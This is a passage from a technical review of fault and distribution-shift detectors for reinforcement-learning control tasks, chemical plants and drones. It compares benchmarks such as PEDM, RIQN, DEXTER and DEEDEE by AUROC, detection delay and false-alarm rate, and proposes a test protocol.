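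Detection times for failed tasks are often measured from a different starting point. Liu, Qing and colleagues measure from the start of the episode because their data record only whether an episode failed, not when it began to go wrong. Their figures are therefore not delays in the sense used here.

Detection delay should be measured up to the moment the alarm reaches the person or system that responds to it. An alarm based on a 16-step prediction can't reach them before the last of the 16 readings arrives. The delay also includes computation time. DEXTER, a detector that extracts statistical features from recent readings, took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the task. At 20 steps a second, each step lasts 50 milliseconds, so a detector that takes 117 milliseconds would fall further behind with every step.

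A false alarm that is still active when the shift begins can also be recorded as a detection with zero delay. For example, if the alarm starts two steps before the shift and lasts ten steps, software that looks for the first score above the threshold from the onset onward will find one immediately. Resetting the monitor after each false alarm prevents this. The engineer should also state whether an alarm at the first shifted reading has a delay of 0 or 1, since both conventions are common.

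### Nine faults on a simulated lander

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew built *OOD-RL-Bench* to test different detectors on the same faults. They demonstrated it on LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft with three engines lands on a pad. The same trained policy controlled the craft in every episode. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Episodes lasted 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

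Five of the faults were added to recordings of normal flights: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden change in the level and spread of the readings, and readings that arrive up to ten steps late. The policy never received these false readings, so the craft flew normally. On a real machine, a sensor fault would also mislead the policy, and the resulting change in flight might make the fault easier or harder to detect.

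The other four faults acted during the flight. One made an engine command stick. The other three made the craft's movements larger than normal, either at every step, only while the main engine was firing, or by an amount that increased gradually over 200 steps.

PEDM, which scores the prediction errors of an ensemble, had the highest mean AUROC of the eight detectors (0.87) but also the longest mean delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of 0.84 and a delay of 49 steps.

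PEDM has a long delay because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Differences in delay therefore reflect the thresholds as well as the detectors. Each cell in the table gives the detector, its AUROC and its mean delay, with a miss counted as 334 steps.

| Fault | Detector with the best AUROC | Fastest detector |
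|---|---|---|
| Late readings | PEDM: 0.70; 323 steps | Recent statistics: 0.53; 73 steps |
| Stuck engine command | Density: 0.92; 45 steps | Distance from normal mean: 0.89; 32 steps |
| Larger movements | PEDM: 0.93; 297 steps | Recent statistics: 0.90; 27 steps |
| Larger movements with main engine only | PEDM: 0.64; 334 steps | CUSUM: 0.47; 146 steps |
| Gradually larger movements | PEDM: 0.87; 326 steps | Recent statistics: 0.80; 81 steps |

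PEDM's delay of 334 steps means that it missed the main-engine fault in all 20 episodes. CUSUM raised alarms sooner, but its AUROC was below chance, which suggests that the alarms had little to do with the fault. On each of the four faults not in the table, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997 and raised the alarm within one step on average.

AUROC also depends on the strength of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when the craft's movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120% larger.

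### Comparing each step with a normal twin

Calculating AUROC by comparing scores before and after the onset within the same episode mixes the effect of a fault with the effect of time passing. For example, a score that just counts steps is useless for detecting faults, but it is always higher after step 166 than before it, so its AUROC is 1 even if there is no fault.

Mittag and colleagues therefore gave each faulty episode a normal twin that started from the same random seed. They compared the faulty episode's scores after the fault began with the twin's scores at the same timesteps, a method they call matched-time comparison. The step counter has identical scores in both episodes, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

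This correction most affected a detector that measures how quickly the craft's path diverges from similar normal paths, lowering its mean AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.94 to 0.87. When the researchers labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, the path-divergence detector reached an AUROC of 0.81, even though those flights contained no faults. The density detector, which scores how rare a state is in normal data, instead tended to give lower scores late in normal flights. Its AUROC on the false labels was 0.38, so a comparison within episodes would have underestimated its performance.

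Matched-time comparison leaves the drift in the score. Suppose a normal score rises by 1 at every step and a fault adds 5. Every faulty step scores higher than the same step of the normal twin, but the AUROC over the last 334 steps is only about 0.51 because it also compares early faulty steps with late normal ones. A monitor in operation has no twin, so it needs a separate baseline for each timestep. In this example, using those baselines raises the AUROC to 1.

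The comparison also includes the consequences of a fault. A stuck engine soon takes the craft to positions and speeds that normal flights never reach. The density detector had the best AUROC for this fault because it reacted to those unusual states, so its result doesn't show that it can identify a faulty engine.

### Fixing the tests in advance

Results from one policy on one task may not carry over to others. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers tested fifteen detectors, including a new one called ACTI, on six simulated tasks. The tasks were the lander, a swinging two-link arm, a simplified version of the game Breakout, and three moving bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid).

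The researchers trained ten policies per task from different random seeds and kept all ten regardless of performance. For each policy, they used separate sets of normal episodes to fit the detectors, calculate the baseline for each timestep, set the thresholds and run the test. They counted each policy as one independent observation because episodes from the same policy share its learned behavior and the detectors fitted to them. Counting each episode separately would make the results look more certain than they are.

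A researcher could also bias a test by trying several shift strengths and reporting the one that suits a favoured detector. Mittag and colleagues prevented this by fixing the strengths before running any detector. They measured how much each fault changed the readings or commands at different settings, then chose five levels, from about 20% to 100% of the largest change they could produce. They rejected combinations of fault and task that they couldn't control well, for example because a higher setting made the actual change smaller.

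Of 54 combinations of fault and task, 39 passed. Only four faults passed on all six tasks: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a change in the level and spread of the readings, and a stuck actuator. The main results cover only these four, so the averages exclude gradual changes, late readings and changes tied to one command. The last two were the hardest faults on the lander, and each failed on four tasks. An engineer should therefore expect lower accuracy than the averages on many dynamics changes. On the lander, for example, ACTI's AUROC was 0.81 for larger movements, 0.72 when they grew gradually and about 0.68 for late readings.

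The researchers had originally required six faults per task. They lowered the minimum to four after this screening, but before they ran any detector.

### ACTI and PEDM

ACTI uses two learned models. One gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and the command. The other works backwards and gives the probability of the present state, given the next state and the command. ACTI takes the difference between the two log-probabilities:

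*c*ₜ = log *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − log *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state and *a*ₜ the command. Some moments, such as a foot hitting the ground, may be hard to predict in both directions. The subtraction is meant to cancel this shared difficulty and leave only what is unusual about the transition. ACTI then measures how far *c*ₜ lies above or below its normal value at that timestep and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

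The table compares ACTI with PEDM and with the plain error of a single forward model. The first four rows are averages over the six tasks, and the last two are medians.

| | ACTI | PEDM | Single forward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate | 12.8% | 22.0% | 24.0% |
| Normal steps above the threshold | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Mean delay (steps) | 11.1 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
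| Computation time per step (microseconds) | 1.7 | 222 | 0.6 |
| Training time (seconds) | 7.3 | 44 | 3.8 |

ACTI separated normal from shifted steps better than PEDM did, especially when the shift was weak. At the weakest of the five shift strengths, ACTI's AUROC was 0.92 and PEDM's was 0.83. The difference in detection delay was not statistically significant. ACTI was also 127 times as fast to compute, but this matters only on machines with very short steps or little computing power. At 20 steps a second, PEDM's 222 microseconds take up less than half a percent of each step.

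The thresholds allow false alarms at 5% of normal steps, so the delays are less impressive than they look. At 20 steps a second, that is an average of one false alarm a second. Random alarms at the same rate would have a mean delay of 19 steps. ACTI's delay of 11.1 steps is shorter, but it doesn't show how long detection would take if the threshold allowed only one false alarm an hour or a day.

The results for DEXTER+C, which applies CUSUM to DEXTER's scores, show how much it matters whether false alarms are counted per step or per episode. Its mean delay was 132 steps, compared with 46 for DEXTER alone, but the two delays correspond to very different false-alarm rates. DEXTER+C's threshold was set from the highest value in each normal episode, so it should raise an alarm in only about 5% of normal episodes, whereas a detector that is above its threshold at 5% of normal steps may raise several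 alarms in an episode.

Plain CUSUM had a mean AUROC of only 0.74 and a delay of 183 steps. It accumulated the readings' deviations from their overall mean, not prediction errors, so this result is weak evidence of how well CUSUM would work in a prediction-error monitor.

The researchers also repeated the check on normal episodes, with part of each falsely labeled "shifted". Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, distinguished that part from the rest although nothing had changed. To check that matched-time comparison still detected real shifts, they randomly swapped the labels of faulty episodes and their twins in blocks of 25 steps. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with true labels than with swapped ones.

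### Smoothing and the control experiment

Mittag and colleagues tested averaging windows of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps on shifts of medium strength. Without smoothing, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.929 and a mean delay of 2.2 steps. With a window of 20, the AUROC rose to 0.969 and the delay to 6.2 steps. They report that a window of 5 keeps most of the accuracy with a shorter delay than a window of 20.

This comparison probably understates the benefit of smoothing. It holds the share of normal steps above the threshold at about 5%, but smoothing also groups those steps into fewer, longer alarms. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging over 20 steps would reduce separate false alarms by more than two-thirds.

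The control ACTI-Forward tests whether comparing forward and backward probabilities improves detection. It has no backward model, but it keeps ACTI's smoothing and its baseline for each timestep. It also matches ACTI's capacity, so a difference in model size can't explain the result.

The comparison with the backward model produced no detectable gain in AUROC. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of the forward-only control, ACTI-Forward, with a 95% interval from 0.004 lower to 0.001 higher. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but the interval includes only a tiny benefit. ACTI-Forward also raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner and had a slightly larger area under the precision–recall curve. The researchers therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, which is also simpler.

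They suggest two reasons. The baseline for each timestep may already remove the difficulty that the backward model was supposed to cancel. The two models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the backward model to add much.

Other parts of the method did help:

| Change to the method | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the models the command as an input | +0.010 | −6.4 |
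| Use a separate baseline for each timestep | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Average over 20 steps instead of 1 | +0.040 | +4.0 |

ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of PEDM, which scores single steps. Smoothing added almost that much to ACTI's AUROC, so the lead may come largely from smoothing, which an engineer could also apply to PEDM. Knowing the command raised AUROC only about a tenth as much as it had in an earlier trial, which used one policy and made comparisons within episodes.

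### A short test protocol

1. Write down what counts as normal operation, when a shift begins, and when two high scores belong to the same alarm.
2. Choose the faults and their strengths before running any detector. Include a gradual change and a fault that appears only with certain commands.
3. Train several policies from different random seeds, fit the monitor separately to each, and report the results for all of them.
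4. Set the threshold on normal episodes and count separate false alarms on new ones. Convert the count to false alarms per hour of operation.
5. Repeat the test at several thresholds, for example at one false alarm a minute, an hour and a day, and give the delay for each. The rarest alarms need the longest recordings.
6. Compare each shifted run with a normal run at the same timesteps. On a real machine, which has no random seed, repeat the same task without the fault. Then give false labels to normal runs and check that the AUROC stays near 0.5.
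7. Report the share of all shifts that the monitor detects by each of several deadlines. Even 30 independent shifts without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that it detects at least about 90% of such shifts.
8. Remove the method's central idea, leave everything else unchanged, and run the test again. Give competing detectors the same smoothing and the same baseline for each timestep.

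## What the benchmarks report

Most published tests of these monitors use simulated control tasks from reinforcement learning. Researchers record a trained policy in normal operation, then change the simulation partway through an episode. Three benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 established this approach, and researchers still use their tasks and faults to test newer detectors.

### Eight changes in seven simulations

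In 2021, Danesh and Fern published a benchmark with seven simulations: a swinging two-link arm (Acrobot), a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole), LunarLander, and four walking or running bodies. Each simulation had 10,000 normal runs for training and 1,000 test runs for each of eight changes. Each change began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the run.

Four changes affected the sensors by adding random noise to some readings, setting them to zero, multiplying them by a constant, or making them drift slowly. The other four changed the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, or altered physical properties such as masses and engine power. Danesh and Fern kept all the changes mild enough that the machine didn't fall or crash soon afterwards, because a crash is easy to detect.

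Their main detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), predicts a range of possible next readings from the earlier ones, without receiving the commands. Five such networks each make eight predictions, and the score is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual readings. CUSUM then turns the scores into alarms.

Each cell in the table gives RIQN's AUROC, mean detection delay in steps, and share of normal steps with an alarm, all for predictions one step ahead.

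| Simulation | Sensor changes | Dynamics changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00; 3.4; 9% | 0.83; 4.2; 9% |
| CartPole | 0.98; 5.1; 17% | 0.84; 3.6; 16% |
| LunarLander | 1.00; 5.1; 7% | 0.82; 6.7; 8% |
| Ant | 1.00; 4.6; 11% | 0.78; 2.6; 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00; 7.3; 12% | 0.83; 2.7; 10% |
| Hopper | 0.99; 4.1; 12% | 0.84; 5.2; 12% |
| Walker2D | 0.74; 4.5; 12% | 0.87; 4.4; 11% |

Two of these figures may be misprints. The delay of 7.3 steps on HalfCheetah doesn't fit the average printed beside it, which implies 4.3. On Walker2D, RIQN's AUROC of 0.74 is far below its usual level, while a random forest reached 0.996 despite being the weakest predictor for sensor changes everywhere else. The Walker2D row may have been entered in reverse order. Across all four predictors in the study, delays ranged from 2.6 to 10.5 steps and false alarms from 7% to 20% of normal steps.

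On Acrobot's sensor changes, an AUROC of 1 means that in each test run every step after the change scored higher than every step before it, so some threshold would have separated the two without false alarms. CUSUM nevertheless raised alarms at 9% of normal steps, so the problem was the alarm rule rather than the score. Danesh and Fern give only one pair of CUSUM settings for all seven simulations, although errors differ in size between machines. This conclusion about the alarm rule is less certain because the best threshold may have varied between runs and the published averages don't quite agree. One table gives RIQN 0.89 on Acrobot over all eight changes, while the figures above imply 0.92.

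Frequent false alarms also make the short delays less impressive. If alarms fell at random on 17% of steps, the first one after a change would come about six steps later on average. RIQN took five steps on CartPole's sensor changes, only about one step fewer. On Acrobot, random alarms at a rate of 9% would take about eleven steps and RIQN took 3.4, so its alarms did respond to the change there. Danesh and Fern wrote that false alarms would have to become rarer by orders of magnitude. RIQN also raised many false alarms in the later comparison with the KL bound.

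Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped with only one kind of change, slow sensor drift. Such drift hardly shows in one step, and longer predictions considerably raised the AUROC for detecting it. For the other sensor changes, predicting one step ahead was usually best. Longer predictions also increased the detection delay by about the number of steps predicted, without reducing false alarms.

Memory made a larger difference. When Danesh and Fern replaced RIQN's recurrent memory with a fixed window of recent readings, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant. Using five networks instead of one raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the simulation. Drawing more than eight predictions from each network did not raise it further.

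### How PEDM scores a transition

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a successor to RIQN that also takes the command as an input. PEDM is an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for every variable in the next state.

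PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in all. It compares each of them with the actual next state *x*, which has *n* variables, and keeps the smallest error:

score = minₖ (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x̂*ₖ,ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

Suppose a quadcopter's climb speed is the only variable and the 1,000 predictions lie between 0.07 and 0.13 metres per second. A reading of 0.12 will almost match one of them, so its score is close to zero. A reading of 0.05 is at least 0.02 from all of them and scores at least 0.0004. Noise therefore adds little to the score if it stays within the range the networks have learned to predict.

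Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum of the 1,000 errors, but the minimum worked best. Using only the spread of the predictions as the score gave an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for PEDM on the same tasks. The spread probably did worse because the networks often made the same mistake after a change.

PEDM was tested on Cartpole, HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, one that pushes an object (Pusher) and one that reaches for a target (Reacher). The five changes tested were altering the body's mass, scaling the commands, adding a constant to them, adding noise to them, and pushing steadily on one part of the body. The minor version of each change was about 1%, and the severe version was up to 100%. The table gives the mean AUROC.

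| Detector and changes | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, severe | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, severe | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN, severe | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| PEDM, minor | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far each transition, including its command, lies from the closest ones in the normal data. It matched PEDM on HalfCheetah but did much worse on Cartpole, where the policy corrected even severe changes so well that the pole stayed in familiar positions. PEDM could still detect the changes because the cart no longer responded to each command as predicted.

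RIQN's low figures are weak evidence against it, since Haider and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. They consider PEDM's failure on minor changes tolerable because they affected the reward by at most 1%.

PEDM also had trouble with slow sensor drift. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, its AUROC for random noise was at least 0.99 in every simulation. For drift, it was 1.00 on Acrobot but only 0.57 to 0.87 in the other simulations, because PEDM predicts only one step ahead.

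The paper compares thresholds by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of shifted steps detected, but it gives neither delays nor false-alarm rates. With the threshold at the highest normal score, F1 was 0.92 on Cartpole and 0.60 on HalfCheetah. With the threshold at the mean normal score, F1 was 0.62 on Cartpole and 0.83 on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues attribute the reversal to the amount of data. The five validation episodes contained 5,000 steps on HalfCheetah and at most 1,000 on the other tasks, and the highest of 5,000 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 1,000. Setting the threshold at the maximum therefore produces a different false-alarm rate on each task.

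### Noise that is correlated over time

The noise in these earlier tests was independent from one step to the next. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, object that real faults often aren't. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes a similar error in every image. They generate such noise with an autoregressive process:

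*Y*ₜ = *φY*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *ε*ₜ is new random noise and *φ* determines how much of the previous value remains. In a second version, the noise depends on its value two steps earlier. The policy trains with uncorrelated noise, which becomes correlated at a random moment in the test episode. The researchers intended the noise's overall size to stay the same, so that a detector could not succeed just by detecting an increase in noise.

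Their own detector, DEXTER, makes no predictions. It takes the last ten values of each variable and calculates hundreds of features from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values, then scores the features. A point that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. DEXTER averages the scores over all the variables.

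To raise alarms, Nasvytis and colleagues added CUSUM to both detectors and called the results DEXTER+C and PEDM+C. They aimed for a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. A missed shift counts as a delay of the full episode, about 200 steps. Each cell below gives the AUROC without CUSUM, then the mean delay with CUSUM, in steps.

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: severe push on the pole | 1.00; 1.1 | 0.56; 200.0 |
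| Cartpole: severe noise in commands | 0.98; 1.7 | 0.55; 69.4 |
| Cartpole: minor scaling of commands | 0.59; 153.1 | 0.76; 44.8 |
| Reacher: severe scaling of commands | 0.95; 196.6 | 0.69; 53.3 |
| Reacher: severe change in body mass | 0.56; 201.0 | 0.73; 52.1 |
| Acrobot: strong sensor noise, one-step correlation | 0.50; 177.2 | 0.99; 8.0 |
| Reacher: strong sensor noise, one-step correlation | 0.87; 18.1 | 0.97; 12.4 |
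| Reacher: strong sensor noise, two-step correlation | 0.50; 200.8 | 0.61; 110.6 |

PEDM detected a severe push on the pole almost at once, but its AUROC for the change in Acrobot's noise was no better than chance. DEXTER had the higher AUROC in 28 of 30 tests with correlated noise on the control tasks. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors, since they fail on different changes.

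Some of PEDM's delays are surprisingly long. On Reacher, its AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes, but PEDM+C needed 53 to 201 steps to detect them. This may be because PEDM+C's CUSUM subtracts only the normal mean from each score. In normal operation, the sum therefore has no tendency to fall and can rise far by chance, so the threshold must be high to keep false alarms rare. Subtracting slightly more than the normal mean would have allowed a lower threshold.

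The detector may also miss its 1% false-alarm target. In the published algorithm, the sum resets at zero during monitoring but not during calibration, and a sum that can't go below zero reaches high values more often. If the scores were independent, this difference would roughly double the false-alarm rate, to about 2% of episodes. The paper reports the target but not the rate achieved.

DEXTER's figures for minor changes need caution too. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten, and on nine it was higher than for the severe version of the same change. A score that measures a shift should do better on larger shifts. One possible cause is that Nasvytis and colleagues subtract any AUROC below 0.5 from 1 before reporting it, so 0.25 becomes 0.75.

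Haider and colleagues' results show how such low values can arise. Their isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.23 on minor Cartpole changes because the first steps of every episode, when the cart moves to a stable position, looked more unusual than anything after the change. Under Nasvytis and colleagues' convention, this score would be 0.77, close to DEXTER's results on the same changes. DEXTER may therefore have been detecting the passage of time on Cartpole. This explanation fits less well on Reacher, where the isolation forest's AUROC was 0.39.

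The paper also includes two detectors from statistics that look for changes in several data streams at once. Nasvytis and colleagues set the detectors' average run length to the length of one episode, which produces a false alarm in more than half of normal episodes. Unsurprisingly, these detectors usually raised an alarm within the first few steps.

### Two statistics instead of a dynamics model

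DEXTER calculates 794 features for each variable. In October 2025, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced them to two. The first is the mean of the last ten readings. The second measures how similar the latest reading is to the other nine:

similarity = *s* exp(−*d*/*σ*²)

Here *d* is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each of the others, and *s* and *σ* adjust the sensitivity. As in DEXTER, an isolation forest scores the results for each variable, and the detector averages the scores.

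Neither statistic measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise. A possible reason is that correlation clearly changes both statistics, even if the noise is no stronger than before. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95. The mean of ten values then has a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 0.32 for independent values, because correlated values tend to be high or low together. The latest value is also closer to the others, so *d* falls from 18 to about 4 on average.

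The table gives the mean AUROC over the 12 tests in each category.

| Correlated noise added to | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| The machine's actual state | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Aljaafari and colleagues say that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all of these tests, but their table shows one exception. With the strongest one-step sensor noise on Reacher, PEDM reached 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82.

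A learned dynamics model can still be far better at detecting changes that affect single transitions. For the severe changes on Reacher, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM's exceeded 0.94 on four of the five. On Pusher, however, DEEDEE had the higher AUROC for four of the five severe changes and was 0.01 behind on the fifth.

However, the Pusher and Reacher results have the same weakness as DEXTER's. In seven of the ten comparisons, DEEDEE's AUROC was the same to two decimal places for the minor and severe versions of a change. A 1% change in a command can hardly be as easy to detect as a severe change, so the scores probably depended largely on something else, such as the stage of the episode. A matched-time comparison, like the one in the 2026 re-evaluation of PEDM and DEXTER, would show how much of DEEDEE's performance remains.

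DEEDEE's clearest advantage is its training time. On 45 episodes of 100 steps, training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The paper claims that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation, which roughly matches the comparison with DEXTER, but DEEDEE trained only about 110 times faster than PEDM. These times cover training, which an engineer usually does once, and not the computation at each step of monitoring. The paper doesn't report detection delays or false-alarm rates.

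### Chemical plants and aircraft

The best-known benchmark in control engineering is the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 simulation of a real chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. It records about 50 variables every three minutes, and its faults include lost feed pressure and a sticking cooling valve. In the usual test, described in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025), the fault begins after eight hours, so detection delay is easy to measure, but many studies report only accuracy or AUROC.

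*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors trained on normal data, with the threshold generally set three standard deviations above the mean error. A set of linear regressions, each predicting one sensor's reading from all the others, had the highest accuracy on 11 of 17 faults. A recurrent neural network (LSTM) that predicts sequences of readings was best on five, and the two tied on one. For a fault in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, the regressions reached 99.7% and the LSTM only 28.6%.

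Accuracy is hard to interpret here. A test recording lasts 48 hours, so if the fault begins after eight hours, 83% of the samples are faulty, and a detector that raised an alarm at every sample would be 83% accurate. The three simplest alternatives, including an autoencoder, never exceeded 87.1%. Ammar Khodja and colleagues say their threshold gave both the fewest false alarms and the most detections, but this can't be true in general, because raising a threshold never adds false alarms. They don't report a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

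Results from different studies of this plant are also hard to compare. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) explains that researchers divide the data differently, use different measures and usually leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which they consider undetectable. These three are also missing from Ammar Khodja and colleagues' results. With all 20 faults included, the graph network had a mean AUROC of about 0.77.

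*LaplaceDiag* shows that an accurate diagnosis can take many hours of data. On two actuator faults in the same plant, it identified the correct actuator in 497 of 498 evaluations, with a false-alarm target of 5%. Each estimate uses a window of 384 predictions, which covers 19.2 hours. The method updates its estimate every 48 minutes, so it could raise an alarm before the window contains only faulty data, but the 497 correct identifications come from checks at the end of each recording.

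Good results on a simulated plant may not carry over to a real one. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated deliberate attacks, and the false-positive limit was 0.1%. At the second of four severity levels in the simulation, the classical statistical detectors found every case of six of the seven disturbances. On the real plant, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors had the lowest rates. Detectors that ranked high in the simulation tended to rank high on the plant too, so a simulation can help engineers choose a detector even though it doesn't predict how often that detector will find a fault.

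Blakely also describes a benchmark in which Hartung and colleagues evaluated 30 methods and compared the Tennessee Eastman simulation with two pilot plants. Scores on the real plants were far below those usually published for the simulation, and no method was consistently best.

The most widely used aircraft recordings are the ALFA data. According to *UAV-SEAD* (2026), they contain 23 engine failures and 24 actuator faults on real fixed-wing drones, with the time of each fault, so they are suitable for measuring detection delay. Weaker faults are much harder to find. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) studied a six-rotor drone with slightly chipped blades. At thresholds that detected 80% of the damage, the false-alarm rate was 55% for CUSUM, 42% for an autoencoder, and 20% for the paper's own method, which compares the likelihoods of healthy and damaged flight.

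The same paper reports that its method detects 81% of cases with 5% blade damage and 93% with 10% damage, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. These figures can't come from the same test as the 80% detection at a 20% false-alarm rate, because a method that detects at least 81% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate would not need a 20% rate to detect 80%. The 81% and 93% figures are therefore not safe estimates of the detection rate on a new flight.

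### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main figures. It includes PEDM's result from the 2026 re-evaluation because that study measured false alarms in the same unit as Danesh and Fern.

| Source | Detector and test | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | RIQN, eight changes | 7–17% of normal steps | 2.6–7.3 steps |
| 2026 re-evaluation | PEDM, four faults | 4.9% of normal steps | 12.5 steps |
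| Nasvytis and colleagues | PEDM+C, severe changes on Cartpole | 1% of normal episodes (target) | 1.1–2.9 steps |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | PEDM+C, severe changes on Reacher | 1% of normal episodes (target) | 53–201 steps |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | DEXTER+C, correlated sensor noise | 1% of normal episodes (target) | 8–197 steps |
| *LaplaceDiag* | Two chemical plant faults | 5% of normal recordings (target) | Correct actuator in 497 of 498 evaluations |
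| *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* | Chipped drone blades | 5% of normal scores | 81–93% of damage |
| Haider and colleagues | PEDM, severe changes | Not reported | AUROC 0.85–0.96 |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | DEEDEE, correlated noise | Not reported | AUROC 0.70–0.96 |
| Ammar Khodja and colleagues | Linear regressions, chemical plant | Not reported | Accuracy 65–99.7% |

The first two rows use the same unit, but RIQN's shorter delays don't show that it is a better detector than PEDM, because RIQN had more false alarms and the two studies used different faults. The three rows from Nasvytis and colleagues use the same false-alarm target and the same method of counting misses. DEXTER+C and PEDM+C can be compared directly where they were tested on the same change, as in the earlier table of their results.

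PEDM+C's 1% chance of a false alarm in a 200-step episode corresponds to an average run length of about 20,000 steps if the risk is constant, while RIQN's alarms at 10% of normal steps correspond to a run length of only about 10. PEDM+C's delays of one to three steps on Cartpole are the best in the table because they come with roughly 2,000 times fewer false alarms than RIQN's, although they apply only to severe changes on a simple machine.

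The CUSUM formula gives a rough estimate of RIQN's delays under the same limit. In the formula, delay is proportional to the logarithm of the average run length, which is 2.3 for 10 steps and 9.9 for 20,000. RIQN's typical delay of four or five steps would therefore grow to about 20, or one second at 20 steps a second. With correlated errors, the true delay could well be longer.

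## Shifts that are missed or found too late

Most shifts in the published benchmarks begin abruptly and soon affect every prediction. Real faults may instead grow slowly, follow a cycle or appear only with certain commands. Some shifts leave the predictions correct, and some faults, such as certain weakened actuators, lower the prediction error. In all these cases, a monitor can miss the shift or raise the alarm only after the machine has crashed.

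### Slow drift in four simulated robots

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong measured how fast a sensor has to drift before a monitor raises an alarm. He used four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and added an offset to their sensor readings that grew at every step. The drift lasted for the 700 steps after the baseline period, so at 0.01 per step the offset reached 7 by the end.

Hong applied three kinds of detector to a world model's prediction errors. The z-score detector raises an alarm when the error rises a set number of standard deviations above the baseline. The variance detector raises one when the errors become more spread out, and the percentile detector when they exceed a high percentile of the baseline errors. He ran 80 episodes per condition and repeated the experiment with world models of three sizes.

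The detection rate rose with the drift rate along a steep S-shaped curve. Below a certain drift rate the detectors hardly responded, and above it they raised the alarm quickly. This happened with every kind of detector and every size of model. With eighty episodes, the estimated detection rate is accurate to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to show such a steep rise.

The curve is probably steep because squared error grows with the square of the offset. If one drift raises the score by half a standard deviation by the end of the episode, a drift four times as fast raises it by eight standard deviations. With a limit at three standard deviations, detection goes from rare to almost certain when the drift rate quadruples.

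### How long a slow drift takes to detect

The boundary also depends on the length of the episode, because a steady drift keeps growing. The weakest drift that Hong's detectors found, 0.0003 per step, reached 0.21 after 700 steps. A drift of 0.0001 per step reached only 0.07 in that time and would have needed 2,100 steps to reach 0.21. A drift below the boundary may therefore be detectable in a longer episode.

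Change-detection theory gives the shortest delay an engineer could hope for. If a drift moves the mean error by *g* standard deviations per step, the shift after *t* steps is *gt*, and that step supplies (*gt*)²/2 units of evidence on average. Adding up *n* steps gives:

evidence ≈ *g*²*n*³ / 6

The table uses the threshold of 13.7 from the example with one false alarm a day. It assumes independent errors, a fixed baseline and a rule designed for exactly this drift.

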